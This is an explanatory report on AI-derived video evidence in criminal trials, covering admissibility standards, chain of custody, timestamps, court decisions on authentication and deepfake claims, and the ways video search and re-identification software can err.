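# AI-Derived Video Evidence in Criminal Trials: Explainability, Reliability and Admissibility

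## What makes video evidence AI-derived, and what courts ask of it

AI-derived video evidence is footage that machine-learning software has found or altered, or a statement that such software has produced about footage. Developers build this software by adjusting it on many examples until its outputs are mostly right, rather than by writing its rules by hand. Police and prosecutors use it to search recordings for a person or a car, follow someone from one camera to the next, sharpen a blurred number plate, and label or summarise what a recording shows. Many of the results are used only in the investigation, but some reach a criminal court, where a judge must decide whether to admit them and a judge or jury must decide how far to believe them.

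Developers can measure how often an AI system is right, but they often cannot explain why it gave a particular output. Courts in the United States, England and Wales, and the rest of Europe must therefore all decide, under their different rules, whether a court has to understand how a system reached its output or whether proof that the system is usually right is enough.

### How common video is, and why software sorts it

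Criminal cases used to involve much less video. In *Deluge Of Video Evidence Overwhelms Criminal Cases*, Lowrey (2026) recalls that in 1995 a single camera a block from the scene caught Timothy McVeigh driving his truck bomb into Oklahoma City. Kimpel writes in *Violent Videos* that American defence lawyers now receive footage from police body-worn cameras, surveillance cameras and phones in even the most routine cases.

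Reliable counts of video evidence are scarce. The broadest estimate, from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, is that about 80 percent of criminal cases included video as of 2016. *Video's Day in Court*, from the Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder, repeats that estimate and explains why it is hard to check. The United States has no readily available database of the videos that parties use at trial, and the federal courts' online record service does not include them.

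British figures are lower, but they cover crimes that police dealt with, many of which never come to trial. *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (Ashby, 2017) analysed 251,195 crimes that the British Transport Police recorded on the railways between 2011 and 2015. Investigators had CCTV in 45 percent of them and judged it useful in 29 percent. *How effective are video surveillance systems* (2019) reports that Dorset's police found a CCTV element in over a third of cases in 2015–2018. Video is probably more common among the cases that reach court, since it helps police find someone to charge. On the other hand, railways probably have more cameras than most places.

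Petersen, Galvin, Johnson and colleagues (2026) write in *The prosecutor's cut* that most cases in many American jurisdictions include body-worn camera footage. Their own data, which cover 29,923 prosecutions in Baltimore from 2016 to 2022, show that footage existed and that prosecutors could get it, but not whether they used it. The American Society of Criminology's *Evidence From Body-Worn Cameras Has Significant Effects On Prosecutorial Decision Making, Outcomes* (2026) states this limit explicitly.

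Sabatino (2025), in *Challenges in Appellate Review of Video- and Audio-Recorded Trial Evidence*, searched American court opinions for the phrase "video evidence" and found 140 cases in 2009 and 1,237 in 2023. In New Jersey, where Sabatino sits as an appellate judge, video exhibits in criminal appeals rose tenfold in five years. Most criminal appeals there still involve no recording, while an Ohio judge put the share with video at about half. The 80 percent figure is best treated as a rough guide to cases at an early stage, since the growth in video evidence is much better established than the share of cases that involve it.

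Prosecutors automate video review because of the volume of footage. Sim Gill, the district attorney of Salt Lake County, gave the example of a 45-minute call attended by five officers wearing cameras, which leaves the prosecutor with nearly four hours of video. KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence* reported in October 2026 that software in Gill's office makes searchable transcripts and flags moments that a lawyer then watches.

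London's Metropolitan Police downloaded 3.4 million body-worn recordings in twelve months, its commissioner said in June 2026 (Rowley, in *The Commissioner's full speech on the Met's use of technology*). Video analytics saved 454 officer days in 23 major investigations with more than 16,000 hours of CCTV. Watching 16,000 hours at normal speed would take about 2,000 eight-hour days, far more than the number saved, so either officers would not have watched all of it without the software or they still watch much of it. Rowley gave no figure for what the software missed.

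Ministers and judges in England and Wales have similar ideas. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) gives the volume of digital material as a main reason for the government's plan to use AI tools to sort evidence. The *Senior Presiding Judge speech to Criminal Courts Improvement Group conference* (2026), published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, went further and outlined a system that would start from the crime report, work out the possible offences and defences, and have access to the CCTV and body-worn video.

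### One burglary, forty cameras

A hypothetical case shows how one tool can serve quite different purposes. Someone breaks into a jeweller's shop at two in the morning, and a passer-by sees a man with a grey rucksack run off. Police collect 240 hours of video, six hours from each of forty cameras on doorbells and buses and in shops and a car park. A detective types the description into a search tool, which returns thirty flags. A flag is the software's signal that a stretch of video contains a given person, object or event.

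**Software finds the footage.** The detective watches all thirty flagged stretches, discards twenty-four (a cyclist, a man with a bin bag) and keeps six. At trial the prosecution plays those six recordings unaltered, and a former colleague recognises the man. Here the flags were only an investigative lead, which is information that directs an inquiry but is not offered to the court as proof. The court needs to know whether the recordings are genuine and what they show. The tool's error rate has little bearing on that, because a tool that is wrong most of the time can still find a genuine recording. Its omissions may matter a great deal, though. If camera 19 filmed another man with a grey rucksack, but the tool did not flag him and nobody watched the rest of the footage, the legal questions are what the police were required to look for and what the prosecution was required to give the defence.

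**Software alters, compiles or generates footage.** Suppose a detective has software sharpen a man's blurred face in footage from an alley camera, then join that clip with five others into one film, with a coloured box around the man. The jury now sees something that no camera recorded. Some sharpening software adds detail derived from other images, which may not match the man's real face. Even if the footage in each clip is otherwise unaltered, jurors who see the same box in all six will assume it marks the same man. A court has to ask whether the film still shows what was in front of the cameras.

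**The software's own output is the proof.** Suppose no clip shows a recognisable face at the shop, but the tool has linked the figure leaving the shop on camera 7 to a man who unlocks his own front door on camera 31, with a score of 0.93. The prosecution offers this link as evidence that they are the same person. Jurors cannot confirm the link by watching the footage, and the score does not necessarily mean there is a 93 percent chance that it is right. The case depends on how often the tool makes false links in night footage of this quality, and on whether anyone can answer questions about the tool in the witness box.

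In practice, the boundaries are not always kept. If the detective tells the jury, "We arrested him because the system matched him," the jury has heard about the match even though the prosecution meant to rely on the clips alone. Rowley combined search and proof in describing video analytics as identifying people, vehicles and events, and so "Turning that footage into usable evidence". The legal treatment should depend on what the prosecution wants the court to accept, not on the product's name or the purpose for which the police bought it.

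### The basic rules of evidence

Courts have long dealt with pictures without special rules. Sabatino traces the practice to the 1850s, when an American court considered a photograph of an oak tree in a boundary dispute, and finds that the same basic principles have generally governed recordings ever since. The American versions of these principles are in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), which bind federal courts and which many states have largely copied.

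Evidence is *relevant* if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. This standard is low, and all the material from the burglary would meet it. A judge may still exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

*Authentication* means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. For the clip from camera 7, the prosecution has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that this camera recorded it that night. *Reliability* means that a method gives correct results often enough, in conditions like those of the case, to be trusted. A printout of the link between cameras 7 and 31 may be authentic because the tool produced it, even if the link is false.

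*Admissibility* is whether the court may consider a piece of evidence, and *weight* is how much that evidence should count once admitted. In a jury trial, the judge rules on admissibility and the jurors decide weight. Much of the argument over AI-derived evidence is about whether the judge or the jurors should deal with doubts about the software. If the judge treats those doubts as a matter of weight, the jurors must deal with them and may have no way to resolve them.

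*Hearsay* is a statement that someone made outside the trial and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it, subject to many exceptions, largely because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines a statement as an assertion by a person. Under that definition, the tool's link is not hearsay, because no person asserted it. The detective's written report about the link can be hearsay, because the detective is a person. The defence therefore cannot raise a hearsay objection to the link itself, even though it cannot cross-examine the tool.

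*Expert testimony* is opinion from a witness with specialised knowledge, whereas ordinary witnesses mostly report what they saw and heard. Someone who tells the jury what a score of 0.93 means, or how a sharpening program works, is giving expert testimony, and American courts test the method behind such an opinion before the jury hears it.

### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

American courts use two tests for expert methods. The older comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision in which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused evidence from an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, a judge admits a novel scientific method only if it is generally accepted in the relevant field, and does not have to assess the science personally. Much depends on which field counts as relevant. For the burglary tool, it could include computer-vision researchers, the analysts who examine video for the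 police, or both.

In 1993, the Supreme Court held in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced *Frye* in federal courts, according to the law firm RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702*. *Daubert* makes the judge a gatekeeper who considers whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Most states have since adopted some form of this test, but others, including Washington State, have kept *Frye*. A Washington State judge applied *Frye* to AI-enhanced video in 2024, according to the Visual Evidence Lab.

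The federal requirements now stand in the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023). The party that offers the expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
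- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The last requirement would matter most in the burglary. A tool may link people correctly in sharp daylight video and do much worse with a hooded figure under a street lamp. Good daylight results would support the method in general but would be weak evidence that it worked on the footage from camera 7.

Judges have not always enforced these requirements. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an account by a participant in the drafting, traces the amendment to complaints that federal courts were ignoring the requirements on data and application, and that forensic experts routinely claimed more certainty than their methods supported. The amendment put the burden of proof into the rule's text. In RumbergerKirk's view, it only clarified the existing standard.

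None of the four requirements mentions explanation. A judge could read "reliable principles and methods" as requiring an expert who can explain how the software works, or could accept good test results instead. The rule is also worded to apply to a witness who testifies as an expert, so it is unclear what happens when a party offers software output without one. A proposed federal Rule 707 would apply the same reliability standard to such output.

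### Free evaluation in continental Europe

Most courts in continental Europe have no general counterpart to *Frye* or Rule 702. Their judges hear nearly all relevant evidence and weigh it freely. Under Section 261 of the German Code of Criminal Procedure, the court decides according to its free conviction, based on the whole hearing. Article 427 of the French code allows proof of an offence by any means unless the law provides otherwise, and the judge decides by inner conviction. These systems do exclude some evidence, chiefly when the authorities obtained it illegally.

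A German court would therefore probably hear about the link between cameras 7 and 31. If the judges lacked the knowledge to assess it, they would call on an expert. They would consider doubts about the software when deciding how much weight to give the link and, unlike an American jury, would have to explain in a written judgment why they believed it or did not.

On either route, a court can face software that performs well in tests but that nobody can fully explain. Some lawyers and researchers hold that a defendant cannot properly contest the output of such software. The Visual Evidence Lab reports that critics of Rule 707 ask how an expert could establish the reliability of a model that nobody can adequately explain. Others hold that measured accuracy, in conditions like those of the case, is what a court needs, and that an explanation can sound convincing while the output is wrong.

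## Chain of custody, timestamps and proof of authenticity

A party that offers a recording must show that it is genuine, whether a detective found it by hand or with software. For the clip from camera 7 in the burglary, the prosecution has to connect the file shown in court to one camera on one night, and answer any suggestion that someone changed it in between. It relies mainly on the chain of custody, the record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. For video, that record has to cover machines as well as people, because recorders and conversion programs often change a file without anyone intending it, and a recorder's clock can be several minutes wrong.

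### From the recorder to the exhibit

Many surveillance recorders store video in a proprietary format that only the manufacturer's player opens properly. Besides the pictures, the file may hold the camera number, the time of each frame and a log of motion alarms. Whoever exports the footage, often a shop manager, can usually choose between this native file and a copy in a common format such as MP4. The copy plays almost anywhere, but making it normally involves compressing the pictures a second time, which loses detail, and the converter may discard the time data.

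Conversion can also distort movement. To save space, many recorders vary the number of frames they keep, for instance six a second on a quiet street and more when something moves. Suppose a recorder kept 300 frames over 50 seconds. A converter that assumes 25 frames a second will turn them into a 12-second clip, in which a man who was walking seems to sprint. Other converters preserve the length by repeating frames, so the man appears to stand still at moments when he was moving. Recorders also drop frames when the network is congested or the disk is too slow, and smooth playback may hide the loss.

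The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), an American body of forensic practitioners, advises investigators to collect the native file and its player, and to treat any converted version as a working copy. OSAC, a body administered by the US standards institute NIST, keeps a registry of forensic standards it considers technically sound. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator has a statutory code. These documents guide good practice, but an American judge can admit footage that police collected without following them.

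Recorders also replace their oldest footage with new footage once the disk is full, often within a few weeks, so police who first ask for the wrong period may be too late to get the right one. This seems to be roughly what happened in *State v. Manning*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided in October 2025. After a beating in a petrol station car park, the company sent a detective footage with the wrong time stamps, and the detective noticed too late to obtain the right footage. The only surviving record of the assault came from an officer's body-worn camera, which had happened to film the surveillance video as he watched it on a screen behind the counter that night.

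### What a hash proves, and what it cannot

A hash is a short value computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and altering a single pixel produces a completely different value. An officer computes the hash when the footage arrives, and an expert computes it again before trial. If the two values match, the file has not changed in between.

A hash can reveal only changes made after it was first computed. If a shop employee cut two minutes out of the footage before exporting it, the shortened file will still match a hash computed after the export. A hash also cannot show that the recorder's clock was right, or that the camera was in the location given on its label. Converting a file changes its hash even when the picture looks identical, so each converted copy needs its own hash and a note of the program and settings used to make it.

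Researchers can construct two different files that have the same hash value under MD5 or SHA-1, two older hashing methods. The known attacks require the forger to prepare both files in advance, so they are of little use to someone who wants to alter an existing recording. SWGDE still accepts both methods for checking that a file is unchanged, though it encourages newer ones. NIST plans to phase out SHA-1 by the end of 2030. A more ordinary weakness is that a person who can replace both the file and the record of its hash can defeat the check, so the two should be stored separately, under different people's control.

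Most systems that police use to store digital evidence log each occasion on which someone opens, copies, shares or deletes a file. If the file's hash shows that it was altered, the log shows who had an opportunity to alter it. Under ISO/IEC 27037, a 2012 international guideline on collecting and preserving digital evidence, a custody record should identify the item, name everyone who had access to it, and give the time, place and reason. It should also name the person responsible for any unavoidable change and justify the change.

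The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, addressed proof of authenticity in guidance of October 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the guidance accepts that logs and stored file data can help rule out later changes to a saved file, but not the possibility that its content was fake from the start.

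Signed provenance is meant to start the protection earlier. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or program that follows it computes a hash of the content, attaches statements about the content's origin and edits, and signs the package with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate. An editing program can add its own signed statement that refers to the earlier one, building a history of the file.

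If camera 7 in the burglary had digitally signed its video at capture, a cut by the shop employee would break the signature. Some surveillance camera makers, including Axis, offer signing inside the camera, but most installed recorders do not have it. Many programs also remove signatures when they convert a file, so a missing signature is no sign of forgery. A valid signature does not prove that the scene was real, because a signing camera pointed at a screen playing a fake video will sign the resulting recording.

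### Several clocks for one event

A single clip can carry four different times, and they often disagree.

| Time | What sets it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen time | The recorder's clock, or the player when someone views the file | The clock may be wrong, and some players convert to the viewing computer's time zone |
| Timestamps inside the file | The camera or recorder, often in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) | A converter may substitute the date of conversion |
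| File-system dates | The computer or USB stick that holds the file | Copying usually resets the creation date |
| Server time | The online service that receives the video | It may mark the upload and not the event |

The time offset is the difference between a recorder's clock and true time at a given moment. It changes because cheap clocks drift, gaining or losing a few seconds a day. A recorder with a working internet connection can keep the offset small by correcting its clock against a time server. But if the connection fails for a month and then returns, the clock jumps back to the right time. An officer who checks it afterwards will find no offset, although every recording from that month carries a wrong time.

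Time zones and daylight saving produce errors of whole hours. A doorbell service may store UTC while a shop's recorder shows local time, and some recorders don't adjust for daylight saving. In Britain and most of the United States, the hour between 01:00 and 02:00 happens twice when clocks go back in autumn. A timestamp of 01:30 that night fits two moments an hour apart, unless the file also records whether daylight saving was in effect.

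### A worked example: 400 seconds slow

SWGDE advises investigators to compare the recorder's clock with an accurate source when they collect it and to note the difference. This is necessary but may not be enough, because the clock's error can change between recording and collection. Suppose police seize the recorder behind camera 7 thirty days after the burglary and find its clock 400 seconds slow. Tests show that the clock loses 5 seconds a day. The footage shows the burglar running out of the shop at an on-screen time of 02:00:00.

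Because the recorder loses time, it was less slow on the night than it was at seizure:

offset on the night = 400 − (5 × 30) = 250 seconds

The true time is therefore 02:04:10, 250 seconds after 02:00:00. An officer who applies the seizure offset unchanged will add 400 seconds and get 02:06:40, two and a half minutes too late.

Suppose a suspect was on a bus, whose camera takes its time from satellites, until he got off around the corner from the shop at 02:04:30. The burglar actually ran away at 02:04:10, when the suspect was still on board, so the suspect has an alibi. The wrong correction puts the escape at 02:06:40, which gives him two minutes and ten seconds to reach the shop, break in and run. That is tight but possible. The same mistake can also help a guilty man. If an accurate doorbell camera three minutes' run from the shop films him at 02:07:30, the true time leaves him three minutes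 and twenty seconds to get there. The wrong time leaves him only fifty seconds, so he appears innocent.

The error can also mislead software that joins sightings from several cameras into one track. Camera 12, which keeps accurate time, is 80 seconds' walk from the shop and films the burglar at 02:05:30. With the wrong correction, he passes camera 12 more than a minute before he leaves the shop, apparently walking towards the shop. A program that rules out impossible journeys would reject this correct link. It might instead link the burglar to another man with a rucksack who passed camera 12 at 02:08:00, 80 seconds after the wrongly corrected time at which the burglar left the shop.

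The calculation assumes that the clock drifted steadily and that nobody reset it during those thirty days. If the recorder lost 4 seconds a day, the burglar left at 02:04:40, and if it lost 6, he left at 02:03:40. The man on the bus keeps his alibi in both cases, since ten seconds would not be enough. Where possible, it is better to find an event on the same night's footage that an accurate clock also recorded, such as the arrival of a police car that the control room logged. This gives the offset close to the time of the burglary, so the calculation no longer depends on the drift over thirty days.

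### What the log should hold after a software search

ISO/IEC 27037 predates the search tools that police now use, and an ordinary custody record will not show how thirty flags came out of 240 hours of video. To let someone else repeat or check the search, the log should also hold:

- the name and version of the software and of the model inside it, because a supplier may update an online service between the search and the trial;
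- the settings, above all the score below which the tool discards a possible match;
- the exact query, since "man with grey rucksack" and "person with bag" may return different people;
- which frames the software examined, because many tools sample one or two a second and can miss someone who crosses the picture quickly;
- the full list of results with their scores, including those that the detective rejected;
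- what the reviewer did: which flags the detective opened, for how long, what the detective decided and why.

The recorder's time correction and the calculation behind it belong there too, because the correction may have determined which links the software treated as possible. If the detective keeps only the six useful clips, nobody can later tell whether the tool flagged the man on camera 19 and the detective passed over him, or the tool never flagged him.

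Federal rule-makers have begun to ask for something similar. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the latest draft of Rule 707, the proposed reliability rule for AI output. The draft's explanatory note would have judges look at what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output.

### How courts decide that a recording is genuine

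American law requires much less than the forensic guidance does. Under Rule 901(a), the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the footage genuine.

*Surveillance Video* (Spiegel, 2024) describes the two usual ways to meet this test in North Carolina. A witness who was present can testify that the video fairly and accurately shows what happened. If no such witness is available, the video can serve as a "silent witness", provided someone testifies that the equipment was working properly and that the footage in court is the footage it recorded. Software will often find clips of moments that no witness remembers, so the second route is likely to matter more as use of the software grows.

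Courts have not settled how much a witness must know to authenticate footage by the silent-witness route, even within one state. In *State v. Moore* (2017), a North Carolina officer went to a petrol station for its footage. The manager had no authority to copy it, so the officer filmed the screen with a phone. He testified that the exhibit matched what he had seen on the screen, and a clerk recognised the defendant in it. The appeals court still held that the judge should not have admitted the video, because no one testified that it accurately showed the events or that the recorder was working.

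In *State v. Jones* (2023), the same court accepted a video through an officer who seems to have known little about the recorder. She said the exhibit matched what she had watched that night, the system worked "to her knowledge", and the footage fitted what the homeowner had told her. The homeowner did not testify. His account was hearsay, but a judge may consider hearsay when deciding whether to admit other evidence.

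The court distinguished *Moore* by pointing to the match with the homeowner's account. That difference is thin, and Spiegel suggests that courts may be growing less strict. In *State v. Mason* (2001), the North Carolina court seemed to want a witness with some expertise in the equipment and gave weight to a missing chain of custody. In *State v. Snead* (2016), the state's supreme court held that authenticating a video does not require a complete chain.

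The Iowa Supreme Court was firmer in *Manning*, holding that the officer could not authenticate the petrol station's surveillance video. He did not know how many cameras the station had, how the system stored footage, or who was zooming in and switching angles while he watched. The court held that the victim could authenticate the video because he remembered the assault up to the second time he hit the ground. It found that admitting the little footage after that point was harmless.

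Missing footage raises a similar problem. In *United States v. Cejas* (Williams, 2014), FBI agents in Indiana mounted a camera on a utility pole to watch a drug dealer's house. The recording skipped every few seconds, for a total of about thirty seconds over a 35-minute video. The defendants argued that the skips made the video unreliable, and that the agent who vouched for it had watched only the live feed and had not been at the scene.

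The federal appeals court rejected both arguments. The agent had worked with many such cameras, had found this one consistently accurate and confirmed that the recording matched what he saw live. The dealer's testimony fitted the date and time on the video. In the court's view, the missing seconds did not stop the jury from following events. Only about 1.4 percent of the recording was missing, but the importance of a gap depends on where it falls. The video showed one brother open and close a toolbox on his truck but did not show him take anything out, and a gap of a few seconds could have hidden him doing so.

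In *United States v. Belt* (Grasz, 2026), the gaps were far longer. A neighbour's home camera recorded part of a fatal assault in South Dakota, in clips separated by 24 seconds to more than 22 minutes. It did not record the car running over the victim, which happened during a gap of nearly five minutes after the last clip of the assault. An FBI agent downloaded the clips from an app on the neighbour's phone later that day. The neighbour died before the trial, and no witness could explain the gaps. The defence blamed the victim's sister, who was the neighbour's niece, and suggested that the neighbour had deleted footage to protect her.

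Two of the three judges upheld the convictions. Several witnesses confirmed what the clips showed, including the fire behind the house, the dark car, the voices and the arrival of a police officer. The gaps also occurred where nothing was happening, which made deliberate deletion unlikely. The majority concluded that the gaps affected only the weight of the footage, and the trial judge had told the jurors to consider them.

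Judge Kelly dissented. The agent did not know the make of the camera or the name of the app, and nobody had shown whether the camera recorded continuously or only when it sensed movement. Kelly argued that without this information the court could not know whether the app let its user delete clips. The dissent seems stronger on the missing footage than on the authenticity of the clips. Six points of agreement with other evidence are good reason to believe that the clips are real, but they do not explain why the crucial five minutes are missing. A hash from the day of the download would not have shown whether footage had been deleted, since any deletion would have come earlier.

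In *Cejas*, witnesses testified about how the camera worked and that it produced accurate results. In *Belt*, nobody could do so, but the majority was satisfied because witnesses could confirm what the camera showed. When software links a figure on one camera to a figure on another, there may be no such witness. The courts also checked the time only loosely. In both cases, the timestamps agreed with testimony about the day or the approximate time of night, which was too imprecise to reveal an error of two and a half minutes.

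### Proof by process and by certificate

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a machine's output by describing the process or system that produced it and showing that it produces an accurate result. Parties rarely rely on the provision, although it looks well suited to software. A 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, found nineteen federal opinions on it from January 2020 to April 2026, seven of them criminal. The party offering the evidence had used the provision in only two of the nineteen. Thirteen also discussed the simpler route of calling a witness with knowledge. Written opinions are a small part of what trial judges decide, so parties may use the provision more often than these numbers suggest.

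The wording of Rule 901(b)(9) is awkward because it mixes authenticity with reliability, and the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried has called for its repeal for this reason. Daniel Capra, the reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, agrees that the provision is a poor fit but worries about how repeal would affect evidence from simple devices such as scales. Furman reports that under a draft note, satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) would not be enough to admit AI output, because the threshold for authenticity is much lower than the threshold for reliability.

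Two provisions added in 2017 let a party replace the live witness with a written certificate, if it gives the other side notice. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, such as a recorder's log of when it was running, and requires a qualified person to certify that the process produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and requires a qualified person to certify a process of digital identification, normally comparing hashes. For camera 7, a Rule 902(14) certificate could establish that the exhibit is an exact copy of what was on the recorder, but not that the recorder's contents were complete or that its clock was right.

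Some judges read the certificates closely. The Texas Law Review essay describes a New York federal judge who refused to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages based on a certificate that did not explain where the information came from or how reliable it was. A Mississippi court refused to treat tracking data from a UPS delivery truck as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. As Furman notes, Rule 902(13) deals with authenticity, so even when a certificate is adequate, the other side may still object that the information is unreliable.

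### When a party says the video is a deepfake

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made recording of something that never happened. In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court held on 9 October 2026 that the mere possibility that a video is a deepfake does not make it inadmissible. Brown (2026) recounts the facts in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The police never found the device that made the video and could not establish the file's history.

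No chain of custody therefore linked the video to a camera, and the only witness to the abuse was the man who committed it. The court held that the woman's detailed recognition was enough for a jury to find the video genuine. The defence also argued that the prosecution needed the original because AI can now make convincing fakes. Iowa's rules allow a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity, and the court held that general examples of deepfakes did not raise such a question about this video.

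Hruska had argued that summer in *Ensuring Digital Integrity* (2026) that Iowa's standard is already too low for digital messages, because a witness who fabricated a message can authenticate it by testifying about its contents. The same concern applies to video, but less strongly in *Amyda*, where the woman would have needed to make a video that reproduced her room and the defendant's hand, or have someone else make it.

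The federal committee has drafted a rule for such disputes, Rule 901(c). A party that alleges fabrication by generative AI would have to present evidence sufficient to support a finding that the item is fabricated in whole or in part. A bare claim would fail, as it did in *Amyda*. If the party succeeds, the other side must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Unlike under Rule 901(a), the judge would then decide whether the item is authentic, instead of asking whether a jury could find that it is. Furman explains that testimony from a witness who recognises the scene would usually no longer be enough, since the witness may sincerely believe that a fake is real.

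The committee is holding the draft in reserve. Few courts have had to deal with deepfakes, and only fifteen respondents to a survey of federal judges reported having done so. Rule-making is slow, so the committee wants text ready in case more courts face them. As of May 2026, it planned to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting on whether the rule is needed and whether it should cover all AI or only generative AI. The low count is some evidence that the problem is still rare, though it cannot include fakes that nobody noticed.

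The draft would not cover some of the hardest cases. Deleting clips from a phone does not involve generative AI, so the dispute in *Belt* would stay under the ordinary threshold. A defendant may also need the native file, the device or its logs to make the first showing, so the burden is heaviest when the history of a video is missing.

In July 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to rehear *United States v. Belt*. A dissenting judge argued that missing content of this kind requires an explanation, and that rapid advances in AI-generated video call for stricter scrutiny of a recording's foundation. Nobody had shown that the footage in *Belt* was AI-generated, so this is an argument for raising the standard generally, which would burden every party with a genuine doorbell video.

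Canada also sets a low threshold for authentication. Under section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act, the party offering an electronic document must show that it is what it is purported to be, which the International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* describes as not an onerous standard. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance creates no new law and does not bind judges. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the guidance provides checklists for acknowledged, unacknowledged and indirect AI evidence. When an expert openly discloses using AI software, the evidence is acknowledged and mainly raises questions of reliability. A fake presented as a real recording is unacknowledged, and the concern is authenticity. If AI only helped a witness draft a statement, the evidence is indirect, and the witness must be able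 to answer for every sentence.

Like the Iowa court, the guidance rejects speculation. It cites *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario decision that accepted that deepfakes are improving but dismissed unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-worn camera footage. But according to Lee, the guidance treats unexplained edits, missing originals and gaps in a file's history as possible support for a challenge. A defendant could point to these without proving how anyone faked the footage, which seems a fairer starting point when the police or a neighbour controlled the device.

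The guidance also tells judges to ask who is vouching for a video. A witness who says "I received this video from another person" shows only that someone has a file. Judges should not rely on spotting fakes by eye, since the visible flaws will disappear as the technology improves. Commercial deepfake detectors are useful for screening but not reliable enough to settle whether a video is authentic, and a party that relies on one should explain its method and error rates through an expert. For tools that identify people by face or voice, the guidance tells judges to ask for evidence of reliability, known limitations and biases, and independent validation.

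## How software flags people and events in video, and how it errs

Software that searches video can flag the wrong person or miss the right one, even when the recording is genuine and correctly timestamped. Search tools work in stages, and each stage receives only what the previous one passed on, so anyone the first stage misses cannot appear in the results. If four stages each keep 95 percent of the suspect's appearances, and their errors are independent, the tool keeps about 81 percent.

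### From frames to tracks

The tool first decodes the file, turning the compressed video back into still pictures called frames. Analysing every frame takes a lot of computation. At 25 frames a second, the 240 hours of video in the burglary would contain 21.6 million frames, whereas a tool that samples one frame a second would analyse 864,000. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for police body-worn cameras that samples at this rate and analyses the footage in 30-second windows. At one frame a second, a man who crosses a camera's view in 0.6 seconds has a 40 percent chance of appearing in none of the sampled frames.

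An object detector takes each sampled frame and returns boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "rucksack" and a numerical confidence score. The tool discards boxes that score below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.25, a hooded figure under a street lamp who scores 0.22 is left out of the search results. A lower threshold would include the figure, but it would also include more bins and shadows mislabelled as people.

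Some detectors look for whatever a written query names. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested several of them on 4,400 forest images that contained no people. When the query asked only for people, 63 to 79 percent of the false "person" boxes from three of the detectors lay over belongings. Adding belongings to the query substantially reduced the false "person" boxes for several detectors. Forest images look little like CCTV, so these percentages may not hold for a city street, but a detective who types only "person" could plausibly get back an abandoned rucksack labelled as a person.

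A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into tracks, each meant to follow one person through one camera's view. It predicts where each box will move next and pairs it with the new box that fits best. When two men pass behind a van together, the tracker may attach each man's earlier track to the other man. After this identity swap, a track that began with the burglar follows a stranger. Tracks also break, so that the tracker labels a man who spends ten seconds behind the van as a new person when he reappears.

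*ForeSea* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a forensic search system that uses a tracker to cut long recordings into short clips of individual people and sets the rest aside. This speeds up the search, but if the detector misses someone, the later stages never examine the footage of that person.

### Recognising a person by clothing and build

Re-identification means trying to recognise the same person on different cameras. The software turns pictures from a track into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that together describe clothing, build and other visible features. Developers train it on pictures of known people until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. To compare two tracks, the software computes a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. The individual numbers usually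 have no meaning a person could interpret, which is one reason a match is hard to explain.

Police already use similar tools. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* describes Track, a Veritone product that identifies people by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, so it can follow someone whose face is hidden. Wrong matches are likely where many people dress alike, and the tool may lose track of someone who takes off a jacket.

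Person re-identification looks close to perfect on standard benchmarks. According to *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025), recent methods have little room left to improve on them. One widely used benchmark, Market-1501, contains 1,501 people filmed by six cameras outside a campus supermarket. Developers usually train on some of these people and test on the others, and the same cameras film both groups.

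Police search footage from cameras that the software's developers have never seen. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) find in *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* that models often fail in unfamiliar settings because viewpoint, background and lighting change. Developers can adapt a model with unlabelled footage from the new cameras, but they may not have it in advance.

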